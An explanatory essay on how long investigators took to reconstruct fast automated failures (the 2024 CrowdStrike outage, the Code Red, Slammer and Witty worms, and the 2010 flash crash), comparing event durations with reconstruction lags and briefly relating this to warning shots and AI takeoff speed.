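# How long it takes to reconstruct failures that happen at machine speed

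## Which dates are compared

A machine-speed failure is one in which computers act on each other, or on the world, faster than people can understand and intervene. A malicious program may spread across the internet within minutes, or trading programs may sell to one another until prices collapse. Much of the harm has already happened by the time anyone works out what to switch off. People then have to reconstruct the failure from records, which usually takes far longer than the failure itself. Regulators took nearly five months to explain the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and rebounded in one afternoon.

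Many of the early cases involve worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer without human help. Each infected machine looks for others to infect, so infections can double many times before anyone notices. Later cases come from automated trading, in which programs use rules and market data to choose the time, price and size of orders. These orders go into an exchange's order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell, and other programs respond to changes in that list within a fraction of a second.

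Since 2026 there have also been failures involving groups of AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it takes actions, such as running code, sending messages and opening web pages, as well as writing text. Its transcript is the stored record of its reasoning, its actions and their results.

Computers write many of their records automatically, so a fast failure leaves a great deal to read. If 100 programs each write 1,000 words of log a minute for one hour, they produce six million words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need 400 hours, or ten working weeks, to read them all, before checking or comparing anything. Investigators search and sample instead of reading everything, but at the start they often don't know what to search for. Many different owners also tend to hold the records, on machines whose clocks disagree, and some machines keep no useful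 record.

### From the first harm to the corrected account

Any such failure has seven dates worth looking up:

- Start: the first harmful action.
- Detection: the moment when someone in a position to respond notices that something is wrong.
- Containment: the end of the acute phase, when the failure stops spreading or doing fresh damage. Repairs may go on for weeks after this.
- First public timeline: the publication of an account of what happened and in what order.
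- Causal account: the publication of an account of why it happened.
- Attribution: the finding of who or what was responsible.
- Correction of the account: the publication of a revised timeline, cause or attribution. There may be several corrections, or none.

These dates can be far apart because each step needs different evidence. To detect a failure, people only need a symptom. To contain it, they need something to switch off or undo, often without needing to know why the machine misbehaved. A timeline needs logs and reliable clocks. A causal account usually needs the program's code, its test history and the people who wrote it. Attribution may be trivial if a company breaks its own product, but it may never happen if the author of a worm leaves no trace. The length of an investigation therefore depends on which step is being timed, and two people who quote different figures for the same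 failure may both be right.

Event duration is the time from the start to containment. Reconstruction lag is the time from containment to the publication of a timeline, a causal account or an attribution. One event therefore has several lags, and a figure for "the lag" means little until one knows which publication it refers to. The ratio compares the two:

ratio = reconstruction lag ÷ event duration

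The ratio is a fair measure of how far human explanation lags behind machine action, but a poor measure of danger, because it rises when people contain failures faster. If an operator stops a failure after one minute instead of an hour, the damage shrinks but the ratio grows about sixtyfold, even though the explanation arrives no later.

The interval between comparable failures often matters more than the ratio of reconstruction time to failure duration. If a failure lasts ten minutes and a causal account appears 30 days later, the ratio is 4,320, but people have plenty of time to learn from it if the next comparable failure is ten years away. If a failure lasts ten days and the account also takes 30 days, the ratio is only 3. But if the next failure comes after 20 days, people will face it without knowing what caused the last one.

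Until the next comparable failure happens, the interval can only be forecast. Its length also depends on what counts as comparable, whether that means a repeat of the same bug or any failure of the same general sort.

The interval also makes reconstruction lag relevant to AI safety. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that reveals a danger early enough to act on. Whether there is time to act depends partly on how soon people understand the event and how soon something worse could follow. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI systems go from roughly human-level ability to abilities far beyond it, which could in principle take decades, years, months or less. Other things equal, a faster takeoff leaves less time between a warning shot and the arrival of systems that could do more damage.

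### A worked example: the CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike, a US security company, makes the Falcon sensor, a program that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. The sensor needs frequent new detection rules, which the company sends out in files. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, testified on 24 September 2024 that CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 of these updates a day and sent each one to all customers at once (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025).

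On 19 July 2024 one such update crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's own count, reported the next day in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024). Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled surgery and some emergency call centres lost service. Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat at the House Committee on Homeland Security hearing, cited an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

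The fullest explanation is in CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). In February 2024 the company released a version of the sensor with a new type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. The definition of this rule type listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This made no difference for nearly five months because every rule of that type had a wildcard ("match anything") in the 21st place, so the sensor never read that input. On 19 July the company sent out two new rules, one of which had a specific criterion in the 21st place. When the sensor tried to read a 21st item from the list of 20, it got an address that did not point to valid memory, and Windows crashed.

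Several checks could have caught this. The Content Validator, the software that examines new rules before release, found nothing wrong because it worked from the definition with 21 inputs. The company's 12 automated test cases all used the wildcard. Four earlier rules of the same type had gone out in March and April without trouble, but they gave engineers too much confidence because none of them had used the faulty part.

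The two dates that set the event's duration are firm. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), a blog post of 20 July, gives 04:09 UTC as the time of release and 05:27 as the time of the fix, 78 minutes later, and the company kept both times in its later review. For 8.5 million machines, that averages about 109,000 a minute, though the actual rate must have varied.

The time of detection is harder to establish. CrowdStrike didn't give it in its alert to customers, its preliminary review or its root cause analysis. Detection must have come before 05:27, but these documents don't show whether engineers took five minutes to notice the failure and 73 to find the cause, or the reverse. This gap matters to anyone who wants to shorten the next failure, because better alarms would help if noticing was slow, while a faster way to undo changes would help if finding the cause was slow.

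The date of the first timeline is also uncertain. CrowdStrike published an alert, *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), at 05:30, three minutes after the fix, and then updated it repeatedly. The surviving version, from 01:40 UTC on 20 July, includes the time stamps of the bad file and the good one, but the company may have added them after 05:30. The first public timeline can therefore only be dated to within about 20 hours of containment.

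CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) lists the remaining dates with times to the minute. At 19:30 UTC on 19 July, the chief executive, George Kurtz, sent a statement that attributed the outage to a defect in the company's update and ruled out a cyberattack. The preliminary review followed at 03:35 on 24 July and the root cause analysis at 16:00 on 6 August. The lags and ratios below are calculated from these times.

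| Date | Time (UTC) | Lag after containment | Ratio to 78 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 19 July, 04:09 | – | – |
| Detection | no published time; before 05:27 | – | – |
| Containment | 19 July, 05:27 | 0 | – |
| Attribution | 19 July, by 19:30 | at most 14 h 3 min | at most 11 |
| First public timeline | 20 July, by 01:40 | at most 20 h 13 min | at most 16 |
| First causal account | 24 July, 03:35 | 4 days 22 h | 91 |
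| Corrected causal account | 6 August, 16:00 | 18 days 11 h | 340 |

So the same investigation took less than a day, five days or two and a half weeks, depending on what one wanted to know.

The figures depend even more on what counts as the end of the event. The fix at 05:27 stopped new machines from picking up the bad file but did not repair many of those that had already crashed. Staff often had to start each one in a special recovery mode and delete the file by hand, and CrowdStrike introduced an automated method only on 22 July. By midnight UTC at the end of 29 July, CrowdStrike counted about 99% of its Windows sensors online again. If that counts as the end, the event lasted almost 11 days, the full causal account came less than 8 days later, and the ratio falls from 340 to 0.7. Containment is the better marker for comparing machine speed with human speed, because recovery went at the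 pace of manual work, though for an airline or a hospital the outage lasted as long as its computers were down.

The explanation was quick by the standards of such cases because CrowdStrike had the code, the test history and the release records in one place, and no attacker was trying to hide anything. The machines also all failed in the same way, so in its root cause analysis the company could follow a single representative crash record line by line to the invalid 21st entry. One record would not be enough to explain a failure in which thousands of programs each did something different.

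Nearly all of the evidence comes from CrowdStrike, the party at fault. Customers could check the file's time stamps on their own disks, and Microsoft published its own crash analysis. But outsiders had no comparable way to check CrowdStrike's account of its internal testing, and the two outside firms it hired to review its code and quality process had only just started when the root cause analysis came out.

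### How the account changed

CrowdStrike changed its explanation as it investigated. On 20 July it wrote of a "logic error", added that it was still working out how the flaw had arisen, and denied that null bytes (stretches of zeros) in the file were involved. Four days later, it wrote in its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) that one faulty rule had passed "due to a bug in the Content Validator". The validator's error is only one of six findings in the analysis of 6 August. The others include the mismatch between 21 and 20 inputs, the lack of a check that would have stopped the sensor from reading past the end of its list, and the release of rules to everyone at once. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, a news report on the August analysis, also noted the change from a fault in the validator to a "confluence" of issues.

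The preliminary review in July was more incomplete than wrong, but someone who had read only that version would repair the validator and might leave the sensor as it was. At the hearing on 24 September, seven weeks after the fuller analysis, Representative Laurel Lee still said that the root cause analysis had blamed the validator, and Meyers did not correct her. He told another member that the trouble was "a issue with the content validator". His written evidence to the House Committee on Homeland Security also described the July rule as having contained "an extra input", which suggests that the mismatch arrived with the update, though it had been in the sensor since February. People do not necessarily take in a correction when it is published, and there is no obvious date to give for when they have.

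### Was 18 days too long?

Whether a ratio of 340 is alarming depends on the interval. On the narrowest reading, the next event could have been hours away, since any of the day's updates might have had the same flaw. At its usual pace, CrowdStrike would have sent out about 180 to 220 more updates between the fix and the full causal account. But the company acted before the full account was ready. According to the root cause analysis, CrowdStrike wrote a patch on 19 July to compare the number of inputs defined with the number supplied, and put it into use on 27 July. On 25 July it added the missing check to the sensor's code, which customers were due to receive by 9 August. Much of the protection against a repeat of this bug was therefore in place, or close to it, by the time the explanation appeared.

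On a broader reading, the comparable event is any security update that crashes its customers' machines. Swalwell gave the example of a faulty 2007 update from Symantec, a rival company, that also crashed Windows computers. The two failures were about 17 years apart, but that is only an upper limit on the interval, because there may have been others in between that Swalwell didn't mention. Even if such failures came once a year, CrowdStrike's lag of 18 days would be only about 5% of the interval. That lag would hardly matter if the only danger were that the next failure would come before anyone had explained the last.

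The Symantec case also shows that an explanation can be available in time and still go unused. According to Swalwell's statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Symantec responded by releasing its updates in stages and building a way to automatically restore a crashed system. In July 2024 CrowdStrike was already releasing its sensor code in stages, but not its detection rules, because, Meyers explained, the company had regarded them as configuration, not code.

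## 2001 to 2005: reconstructing Code Red, Slammer and Witty

People who investigate a worm start with much less evidence than CrowdStrike had. The worm's author is usually hiding, and the victims are strangers in many countries, most of whom don't know their machines are infected. But anyone the worm reaches can capture a copy and take it apart. And a worm that chooses its targets at random sends a predictable share of its traffic to addresses where there is no machine.

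Investigators of Code Red (2001), Slammer (2003) and Witty (2004) studied each worm's program to learn what it could do, including things it hadn't done yet. They used stray traffic to learn how many machines it had infected and how fast.

### How a network telescope times a worm

Internet addresses at the time were 32-bit numbers, so there were about 4.3 billion (2^32). A network telescope is a block of unused addresses whose incoming traffic researchers record. Hardly anyone has a good reason to send data to an unused address, so most of what arrives comes from attacks, faults or people looking for weak machines. The Cooperative Association for Internet Data Analysis (CAIDA), a research group at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, used a telescope of about 16.8 million addresses (2^24), or 1/256 of all addresses.

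A worm that picks addresses at random will hit such a block once in every 256 attempts, or scans, on average. Researchers can estimate several things from that fraction:

- Scanning rate: if 11,000 scans a second reach the telescope, the worm's copies are together sending about 256 times as many, or 2.8 million.
- Number of infected machines: each packet (the unit in which data crosses the internet) carries its sender's address, so the number of different senders gives a rough minimum.
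- Time of infection: a newly infected machine that makes s scans a second takes 256 ÷ s seconds on average to hit the telescope.

Each copy of Code Red made about 11 scans a second, according to *Code-Red*, a November 2002 conference paper by Moore, Shannon and claffy. At that rate, the San Diego telescope would detect a new infection after about 23 seconds on average, while a telescope with 65,536 addresses would need about 100 minutes.

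These estimates hold only if the worm scans at random, the telescope records everything sent to it, and one address corresponds to one machine. Each of these conditions failed for at least one of the three worms, and much of the later research went into working out by how much.

### The growth equation

Suppose that N machines on the internet have the flaw that a worm exploits, and that each infected machine makes s scans a second. A scan hits one of the N machines with probability N ÷ 2^32, so each copy of the worm finds vulnerable machines at the rate

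K = s × N ÷ 2^32

If the worm has already infected a share a of the N machines, then the same share of its hits is wasted. The infected share grows at the rate

da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

This is the logistic equation, and its solution is

a(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−K(t − T)))

where T is the moment at which the worm has infected half the vulnerable machines. At the start a is close to zero, growth is almost exactly exponential, and the number of infected machines doubles every

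ln 2 ÷ K ≈ 0.69 ÷ K

Later, more and more of the worm's scans reach machines it has already infected, and the curve flattens. The researchers who studied Slammer called this the random constant spread model because it assumes every copy scans at the same steady rate.

A worm has to double only about 18.5 times to spread from one machine to 359,000. That takes about 11 hours if it doubles every 37 minutes and under three minutes if it doubles every 8.5 seconds.

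### Code Red: what the program revealed

On 18 June 2001 eEye Digital Security, a California security company, announced a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, and Microsoft issued a patch. The Code Red worm began to exploit the flaw on 12 July. The next day two network administrators sent eEye logs of the attacks, and eEye's Ryan Permeh and Marc Maiffret began to disassemble the worm, turning its machine code back into instructions a person can read.

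*Initial analysis of the .ida "Code Red" Worm* (Maiffret, 2001) came out on 17 July, five days after the worm appeared. It already described a mistake by the worm's author. Every copy started its random number generator from the same value, or seed, so they all worked through the same list of addresses and kept attacking machines that other copies had already reached.

At 05:40 UTC on 19 July, *Full analysis of the .ida "Code Red" worm* (Maiffret, 2001) added the more urgent finding that the worm instructed infected machines to flood a White House web server with data. It also explained why owners had noticed so little. Microsoft's server software logged a request only after processing it, and the worm took control before then, so an infected server had no record of the attack in its own web logs. The useful records came from intrusion detection systems, which monitor network traffic and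 already had a description of the flaw.

This full analysis got the trigger wrong, putting the flood between 20:00 and 23:59 UTC each day. After a note from someone at Symantec, Maiffret (2001) corrected this in *Update to "Code Red" Worm. Its a date bomb, not time*, at 20:54 UTC on 19 July. The worm would spread from the 1st to the 19th of the month and attack from the 20th, which began about three hours after the correction. A defender who relied on the earlier version would have expected the flood to stop at midnight UTC, when it actually started.

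Meanwhile the worm had become much more dangerous. According to the full analysis, it would have infected far more systems if it had used truly random addresses. About four hours after Maiffret posted the analysis, a version with a random seed began to spread, though the later studies don't connect the two events. This version infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. On the afternoon of the 19th, Maiffret roughly estimated that 300,000 infected machines would each send 410 megabytes every four and a half hours, a combined total of about 123 terabytes each time.

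The flood did not take the White House site down. The worm targeted a single hard-coded IP address instead of the site's name. Russell (2001) reported in the thread *Full analysis of the .ida "Code Red" worm*, at 01:35 UTC on 20 July, that BBN, apparently the site's internet provider, had blocked that address where its network met other networks, and that the site was still working at a neighbouring address. The worm also checked that its target was answering before it sent the flood. The CAIDA researchers Moore and Shannon (2001) judged in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* that these features made the attack trivially easy to disable.

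Russell did not record when BBN set up the block or who had warned it. If BBN acted before midnight, someone must have found the address by reading the worm's code, because no copy had yet attacked that address. If BBN acted after midnight, it had at most 95 minutes to set up the block, and a published analysis already contained the address.

The worm's code also showed that the danger would return, because its schedule restarted each month. Maiffret pointed this out on 19 July, leaving 12 days before 1 August. *Code Red* (2001), by NIPC, the US government's centre for protecting infrastructure from attack, describes the public campaign that government agencies and companies ran in the last week. Just before 1 August, a participant in the network operators' thread *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?* forecast that 100,000 to 300,000 machines would be infected again within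 hours. By the end of that day, CAIDA had counted about 275,000 infected machines.

The warning was early and correct but did little to stop the second outbreak. Each day from 24 July, CAIDA tested 10,000 addresses drawn at random from those infected on 19 July. The number of repaired machines rose by about 1.5% a day until the end of July. The repaired share jumped from 32% to 64% only after the worm had started spreading again. One company could block an address, but hundreds of thousands of owners had to repair their servers. Many of them may not have known they had a server to repair. Infections rose at about 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening, which suggested to CAIDA that many of the infected machines were office desktop computers with the web server running unnoticed.

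### Code Red: what the traffic revealed

CAIDA's count of infected machines was public by 24 July, when the San Diego Supercomputer Center issued the press release *CAIDA Network Researchers Track the Worldwide Spread of the "Code Red" Worm* (2001). The acute phase had ended at midnight UTC on 20 July, when the worm switched from spreading to flooding. A timeline with infection rates was available four or five days after the 14-hour event. The conference paper by Moore and colleagues followed about fifteen and a half months after the outbreak.

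The Code Red data are incomplete around the peak of the worm's spread. At 16:30 UTC on 19 July, with infections at about 2,000 a minute, a filter on a campus router cut off the telescope's traffic to relieve congestion. The researchers had to use sampled records from the router instead, and these were missing from 16:51 to 17:21. All the machines infected in that half hour appear in the data at once, as a false spike of 7,700 in a single minute. Because of this gap, nobody could determine how long the peak had lasted.

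With more time the researchers learned how the first version began. They rewrote its random number generator and listed the addresses that every copy would scan. Twenty-three of these lay inside the telescope, and they were the same 23 that infected machines had been scanning. Any machine that caught this version from another machine had to be on the list. The first three machines to scan the telescope were not on it, so the researchers concluded that someone had planted the worm on them by hand. One appeared to be in Cambridge, Massachusetts, one in Atlanta and one in Foshan, China. These locations were evidence of where the worm started but not of who started it, since an attacker can break into a machine anywhere. The worm left the message "Hacked by Chinese" on some web pages, but the researchers found no evidence for or against Chinese involvement.

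The later work also showed that counting addresses becomes unreliable after about a day. Between 2 and 16 August the telescope recorded two million infected addresses, but never more than about 143,000 active within the same ten minutes. Internet providers often give a machine a new address each time it connects, so the count included many machines several times. It also missed machines in offices and homes where several shared one address.

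On 4 August an unrelated worm, Code Red II, began to exploit the same flaw. CAIDA could not tell the two apart because it was recording only packet headers, not contents. The 2002 paper does not say who wrote either worm. It also repeats part of a small error from the first web report, which dated the virulent version to 17 July, 29 days after eEye's announcement. The paper corrected the date to 19 July but left the interval at 29 days instead of changing it to 31.

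### Slammer: a timeline in a week

Slammer, also known as Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It attacked Microsoft's database software and could infect a machine with a single 404-byte packet. Code Red had to open a connection and wait for a reply before it could send itself, so its copies spent most of their time waiting. Slammer sent its packet and moved straight on to the next address, so usually only the machine's internet connection limited its speed.

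*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, reports that the average copy of Slammer made about 4,000 scans a second in the early phase, and the fastest observed made 26,000. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with 37 minutes for Code Red. After about three minutes the copies were together making 55 million scans a second and had begun to overload the networks they depended on. Within 10 minutes Slammer had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all. Although the worm carried no instructions to do damage, its traffic put cash machines out of service, disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle and led airlines to cancel flights.

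No one stopped Slammer from spreading. Many sites began filtering out its packets within an hour, which relieved the congestion, but the worm had long since found almost every machine it could infect. The natural duration of the event is therefore the 10 minutes Slammer took to find those machines, although network problems lasted for hours. In the slides *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, Weaver, Staniford and colleagues put the time available to do anything useful at between 30 seconds and a minute.

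The researchers announced their report on Friday 31 January. That evening Updegrove forwarded the announcement to security staff at other universities, commenting that it agreed with what his own university had inferred from its logs (*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, 2003). **Reconstructing the Slammer timeline therefore took less than seven days, not the months commonly assumed.** The January report already had the main findings, including the count of 74,856 infected addresses. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), published in the journal's July–August issue, mostly added an explanation of why network equipment had failed, a description of the telescopes and a short note on the worm's unknown author.

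### Why nobody knows how many machines Slammer infected

The figure of 75,000 is a minimum, and the reason lies in the worm's random number generator. Slammer used a common type called a linear congruential generator, which produces each number from the one before:

next = (a × current + b) mod 2^32

"Mod 2^32" means keeping only the last 32 binary digits. Microsoft's standard version has a = 214,013 and b = 2,531,011, and because b is odd, the sequence passes through all 4.3 billion numbers before it repeats. Slammer's author seems to have wanted to subtract a negative number instead of adding a positive one, which would avoid a string of zeros in the code. But the negative number was off by one, and the code added it instead of subtracting it. Another wrong instruction failed to clear a part of the processor's memory, so a leftover value also got mixed into b.

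As a result, b was always a multiple of four, and with these numbers that kept the last two binary digits the same in every output. The worm put those two digits into the first part of each address, so each copy could only ever reach at most a quarter of the internet. It often reached much less, because the sequence also broke up into many separate loops. Roughly three in four copies could never send a packet to a given monitored block.

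The researchers could still measure the total scanning rate. Each copy took its seed from the number of milliseconds since its machine had started, so the copies were spread across the loops in proportion to the size of each loop. Together they covered the address space evenly, and a telescope still received a proportional share of all scans. The 90% figure is based on this rate and on how much of the internet the scans had covered. The researchers could not count machines that never sent a packet to a telescope, or determine when each machine was infected.

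The team's telescopes covered only about 1/16,384 of the internet. The best record of the early spread, from the University of Wisconsin, broke off about 2 minutes and 40 seconds after the worm started.

The January report also seems to contain an error. It gives the initial infection rate as 7 new machines a minute for each copy and equates this with a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. But 8.5 seconds is roughly the average time one copy takes to infect another machine (60 ÷ 7). The growth equation gives a doubling time 0.69 times as long, or about 5.9 seconds. At 4,000 scans a second, a doubling time of 8.5 seconds implies about 88,000 vulnerable machines, and 5.9 seconds implies about 125,000. Both are consistent with the minimum of 75,000. The journal article omits both the infection rate and the 8.5 seconds without comment. With either doubling time, Slammer spread well over 200 times as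 fast as Code Red.

Press reports introduced another error. Williams (2003), in *Study*, a news story of 3 February, applied the 8.5-second doubling time to the first three minutes instead of the first minute. That would be 21 doublings, enough to turn one infected machine into more than two million.

After the journal article was published, the total number of infections and the machine where Slammer started were still unknown. According to Moore and colleagues, the code contained no signature or comments, its author had borrowed much of it from a published example, and no one had claimed it. They also noted that if the worm had stopped scanning after 10 minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and many infected machines might never have been found.

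### Witty: recovering the generator from a single packet

Witty appeared at about 04:45 UTC on 20 March 2004 and infected some 12,000 machines in 75 minutes. It attacked security products made by Internet Security Systems and, unlike Slammer, destroyed data on its victims' disks. Colleen Shannon and David Moore of CAIDA published an account of its spread by August 2004. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver later used the same recordings to reconstruct the outbreak in far more detail in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (2005).

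They started from the disassembled program. On each new victim Witty took a seed from the clock that counts milliseconds since the machine started, and sent 20,000 copies of itself to random addresses. It then picked one of eight possible disk numbers at random. If that disk existed, Witty overwrote a random part of it, took a new seed and began again. If the disk didn't exist, Witty sent another 20,000 copies without a new seed. The reconstruction went like this:

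1. *Know the sequence.* Witty used the same type of generator as Slammer, this time without the errors. Each number fixes the next one, and the formula also runs backwards, so a single complete number gives away the whole sequence.
2. *Complete a number from one packet.* Each packet used up four numbers in a row. The first 16 binary digits of two numbers made up the destination address, and 16 digits of the next made up the port, a label that directs data to a program on the receiving machine. The fourth number set the packet's size. The first half of the address therefore shows 16 of a number's 32 digits and leaves 65,536 possibilities for the rest. The researchers tried every one, ran the formula forward and kept those that reproduced the second half of the address. About two survived on average, and checking those against the port always left exactly one.
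3. *Count the missing packets.* With two packets from the same machine, they could run the formula from one to the other and count the steps. Dividing by four gave the number of packets sent in between, including all those the telescope never saw.
4. *Find the disk attempts.* Choosing a disk used up one extra number. Where the gap between two packets was not a multiple of four steps, Witty had tried a disk that didn't exist. Where no reasonable number of steps connected two packets, it had probably taken a new seed.
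5. *Find the seed.* The first failed disk attempt after a new seed comes 20,000 packets, or 80,000 steps, after that seed. Moving back 80,000 steps from the packets on either side of the failed attempt gives a range in which the seed must lie. Later failures narrow the range, though it may still hold hundreds or thousands of candidates. But the true seeds are clock readings, so for any one machine they must rise by 1,000 for every second that passes. Plotted against time, the true seeds fall on a straight line and the false ones scatter.

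Kumar and colleagues used the seeds to work out when 784 machines had last started, to within a fraction of a second. Nearly half had been running for less than five days. They could also count a machine's disks, because the sequence showed which disk Witty had tried and what the worm did next showed whether that disk existed. Of 100 machines they checked, 52 had one disk and 32 had two.

The researchers also used the number of packets each machine sent between two sightings to work out the speed of its internet connection. This revealed that CAIDA's telescope was losing packets. Its 100-megabit connection was full after about 800 seconds, and from then on it lost nearly 30% of incoming packets. Multiplying its traffic by 256, as researchers had done for earlier worms, would therefore have underestimated the worm's total traffic. Even after the researchers corrected for such losses, estimates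 from CAIDA's telescope and a second one in Wisconsin agreed to within 5% for only 29 of 900 networks, because each telescope had better connections to some parts of the internet than to others.

### Who infected whom

Once the researchers had a machine's seeds, they could list every packet it had sent, including those that never reached a telescope. To find out how a given victim caught the worm, they looked for infected machines that had sent it a packet shortly before it first appeared. These packets were heavily concentrated in the 10 seconds before a victim's first appearance. Chance could not explain this, because two infected machines had only about a 1% probability of scanning the same address within the same 10 seconds. The paper shows that the method works, but when it came out the researchers were still planning to build a full family tree of the infections.

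The researchers also found that Witty could not reach every address. It built each address from halves of two successive numbers, which skipped 431,554,560 addresses, about 10% of the internet, and produced an equal number twice in each full cycle. Machines at the doubly scanned addresses caught the worm faster, as the growth equation predicts. But 404 of the 12,451 infected addresses were ones that Witty could never have scanned, and 12 of those appeared in the first 10 seconds. These machines were probably on a hit list, a set of vulnerable targets the attacker had prepared in advance.

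Other early infections supported the same conclusion. At a single US military site, 110 of the 135 infected machines appeared within 10 seconds of the start, which random scanning could not have achieved. Shannon and Moore had noticed this in 2004 but could not tell whether the machines were on a hit list or already under the attacker's control. The 2005 analysis showed that they were running the ordinary worm, including its reseeding, which favours the hit list. The researchers also rejected the explanation that these machines had caught the worm early because they were monitoring traffic for a large block of addresses, since many of them had begun scanning before any infected machine had sent a packet to their part of the network.

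One machine did not fit the worm's sequence. It appeared just after the worm began to spread and sent valid copies of Witty, but only to addresses of a restricted form and always in packets of the same size. The researchers concluded that it was very likely Patient Zero, the machine from which the attacker launched the worm, running a separate and poorly tested launch program. Its address belonged to a European internet provider that served ordinary customers, and the researchers passed the address to law enforcement.

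This is the closest any of these studies came to attribution, but it does not identify the attacker. Attackers often work through a chain of other people's machines, so the owner of Patient Zero may have been another victim. The researchers also speculated, without direct evidence, that the attacker was an insider at Internet Security Systems, because he or she seemed to know where the company's products were installed and to have built the worm very quickly.

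Their method also needed luck, since a worm with a stronger random number generator would have resisted it. The researchers described the work as labour-intensive and partly serendipitous, because at first they had not realised that some of these measurements were possible. They expected that other attack programs would often have similar weaknesses. Of ten well-known flooding tools they looked at, six used simple generators and four used no random numbers at all.

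### The lags and the intervals

The table compares the first published timelines. The ratios follow from the dates and are approximate.

| Worm | Event duration | First published timeline | Lag | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, random-seed version | 14 hours | by 24 July 2001 | 4 to 5 days | 7 to 9 |
| Slammer | 10 minutes | 31 January 2003 | 6 to 7 days | about 950 |
| Witty | 75 minutes | by August 2004 | at most 5½ months | at most 3,150 |

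The ratios for Code Red and Slammer differ greatly, almost entirely because the events differed in length. The first timeline of each took about a week or less, even though Slammer did its damage about 80 times as fast. The entry for Witty is an upper limit because it uses the date of a printed article, and results can circulate months before they are printed, as the Slammer team's did.

All these timelines were available before the next comparable event. Code Red returned after 12 days, Slammer came 18 months later and Witty 14 months after that. But the time available during an outbreak shrank. The Internet Security Alliance's 2003 testimony to Congress, *Computer Viruses*, estimated that the time between the first report and widespread damage was days for Code Red, less than an hour for the Nimda worm a few months later, and minutes for Slammer.

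In January 2003 the Slammer researchers also wrote that worms had become fast enough to threaten software with 20,000 users or fewer, which attackers had previously had little reason to target. By the growth equation, a worm spreads about four times more slowly through a population of 20,000 than through one of 75,000, so a worm that scanned as fast as Slammer would still need less than an hour. The researchers urged automated defences because no administrator could react in time. Fourteen months later Witty attacked a population of about 20,000 machines by exploiting the security software they ran.

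## 2010: five months to explain the flash crash

Most of the evidence from the US flash crash of 6 May 2010 was in the private records of exchanges and trading firms, whereas researchers with a network telescope could record a worm's traffic without asking permission. Government staff had to request the records, fit them together and then interview the people whose programs had made the trades.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) both investigated because the crash affected markets that each of them regulated. The CFTC oversees futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date, and the SEC oversees shares. The E-Mini links the two markets because it is a future on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. A trader who expects shares to fall can sell E-Minis instead of selling shares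 in all 500 companies. Traders can use SPY in much the same way within the share market. It is an exchange-traded fund (ETF), a fund whose own shares trade on an exchange, and its price follows the same index.

### Half an hour of trading

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the CFTC, describes the day's events. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reproduces its executive summary. Prices had been falling since the morning on news of the European debt crisis, and by 14:30 New York time the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. Standing orders to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early in the day to $2.65 billion. Traders call this a loss of liquidity. With fewer buyers waiting, each sale pushes the price down further.

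| Time | E-Mini future | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | A large investor's program starts selling | Prices drift lower |
| 14:41–14:44 | Price falls about 3% | SPY falls about 3% |
| 14:45:13–14:45:27 | Price falls another 1.7%, to the day's low of 1,056 | Many firms' automated systems stop trading at about this time |
| 14:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading for five seconds | Trading continues |
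| 14:45:33 | Trading resumes; the price steadies, then climbs | SPY recovers soon afterwards, but some shares keep falling |
| about 14:51 | The large investor's program finishes | Some shares still trade at absurd prices |
| about 15:00 | | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) started the five-second pause automatically. It checked for stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price drops to a set level. If the latest trade would set off a chain of these orders and move the E-Mini more than six points in either direction, the software stopped trading. It had done so several times during the financial crisis of autumn 2008.

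Some individual shares and ETFs fared much worse than the index. Between 14:40 and 15:00 about two billion shares changed hands, over 98% of them within 10% of their 14:40 price. But in more than 300 securities, over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the 14:40 price, some at a penny and some at $100,000. These prices came from stub quotes, which are quotes so extreme that nobody should accept them. Market makers, firms that commit to quoting both a buying and a selling price, can use them to meet that obligation when they don't want to trade. On 6 May some customers had told their brokers to sell at whatever price was available, and the stub quotes were the only offers to buy that were left.

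After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the securities industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel every trade made at a price 60% or more away from the 14:40 price, so a sale at 55% below that price stood. The exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

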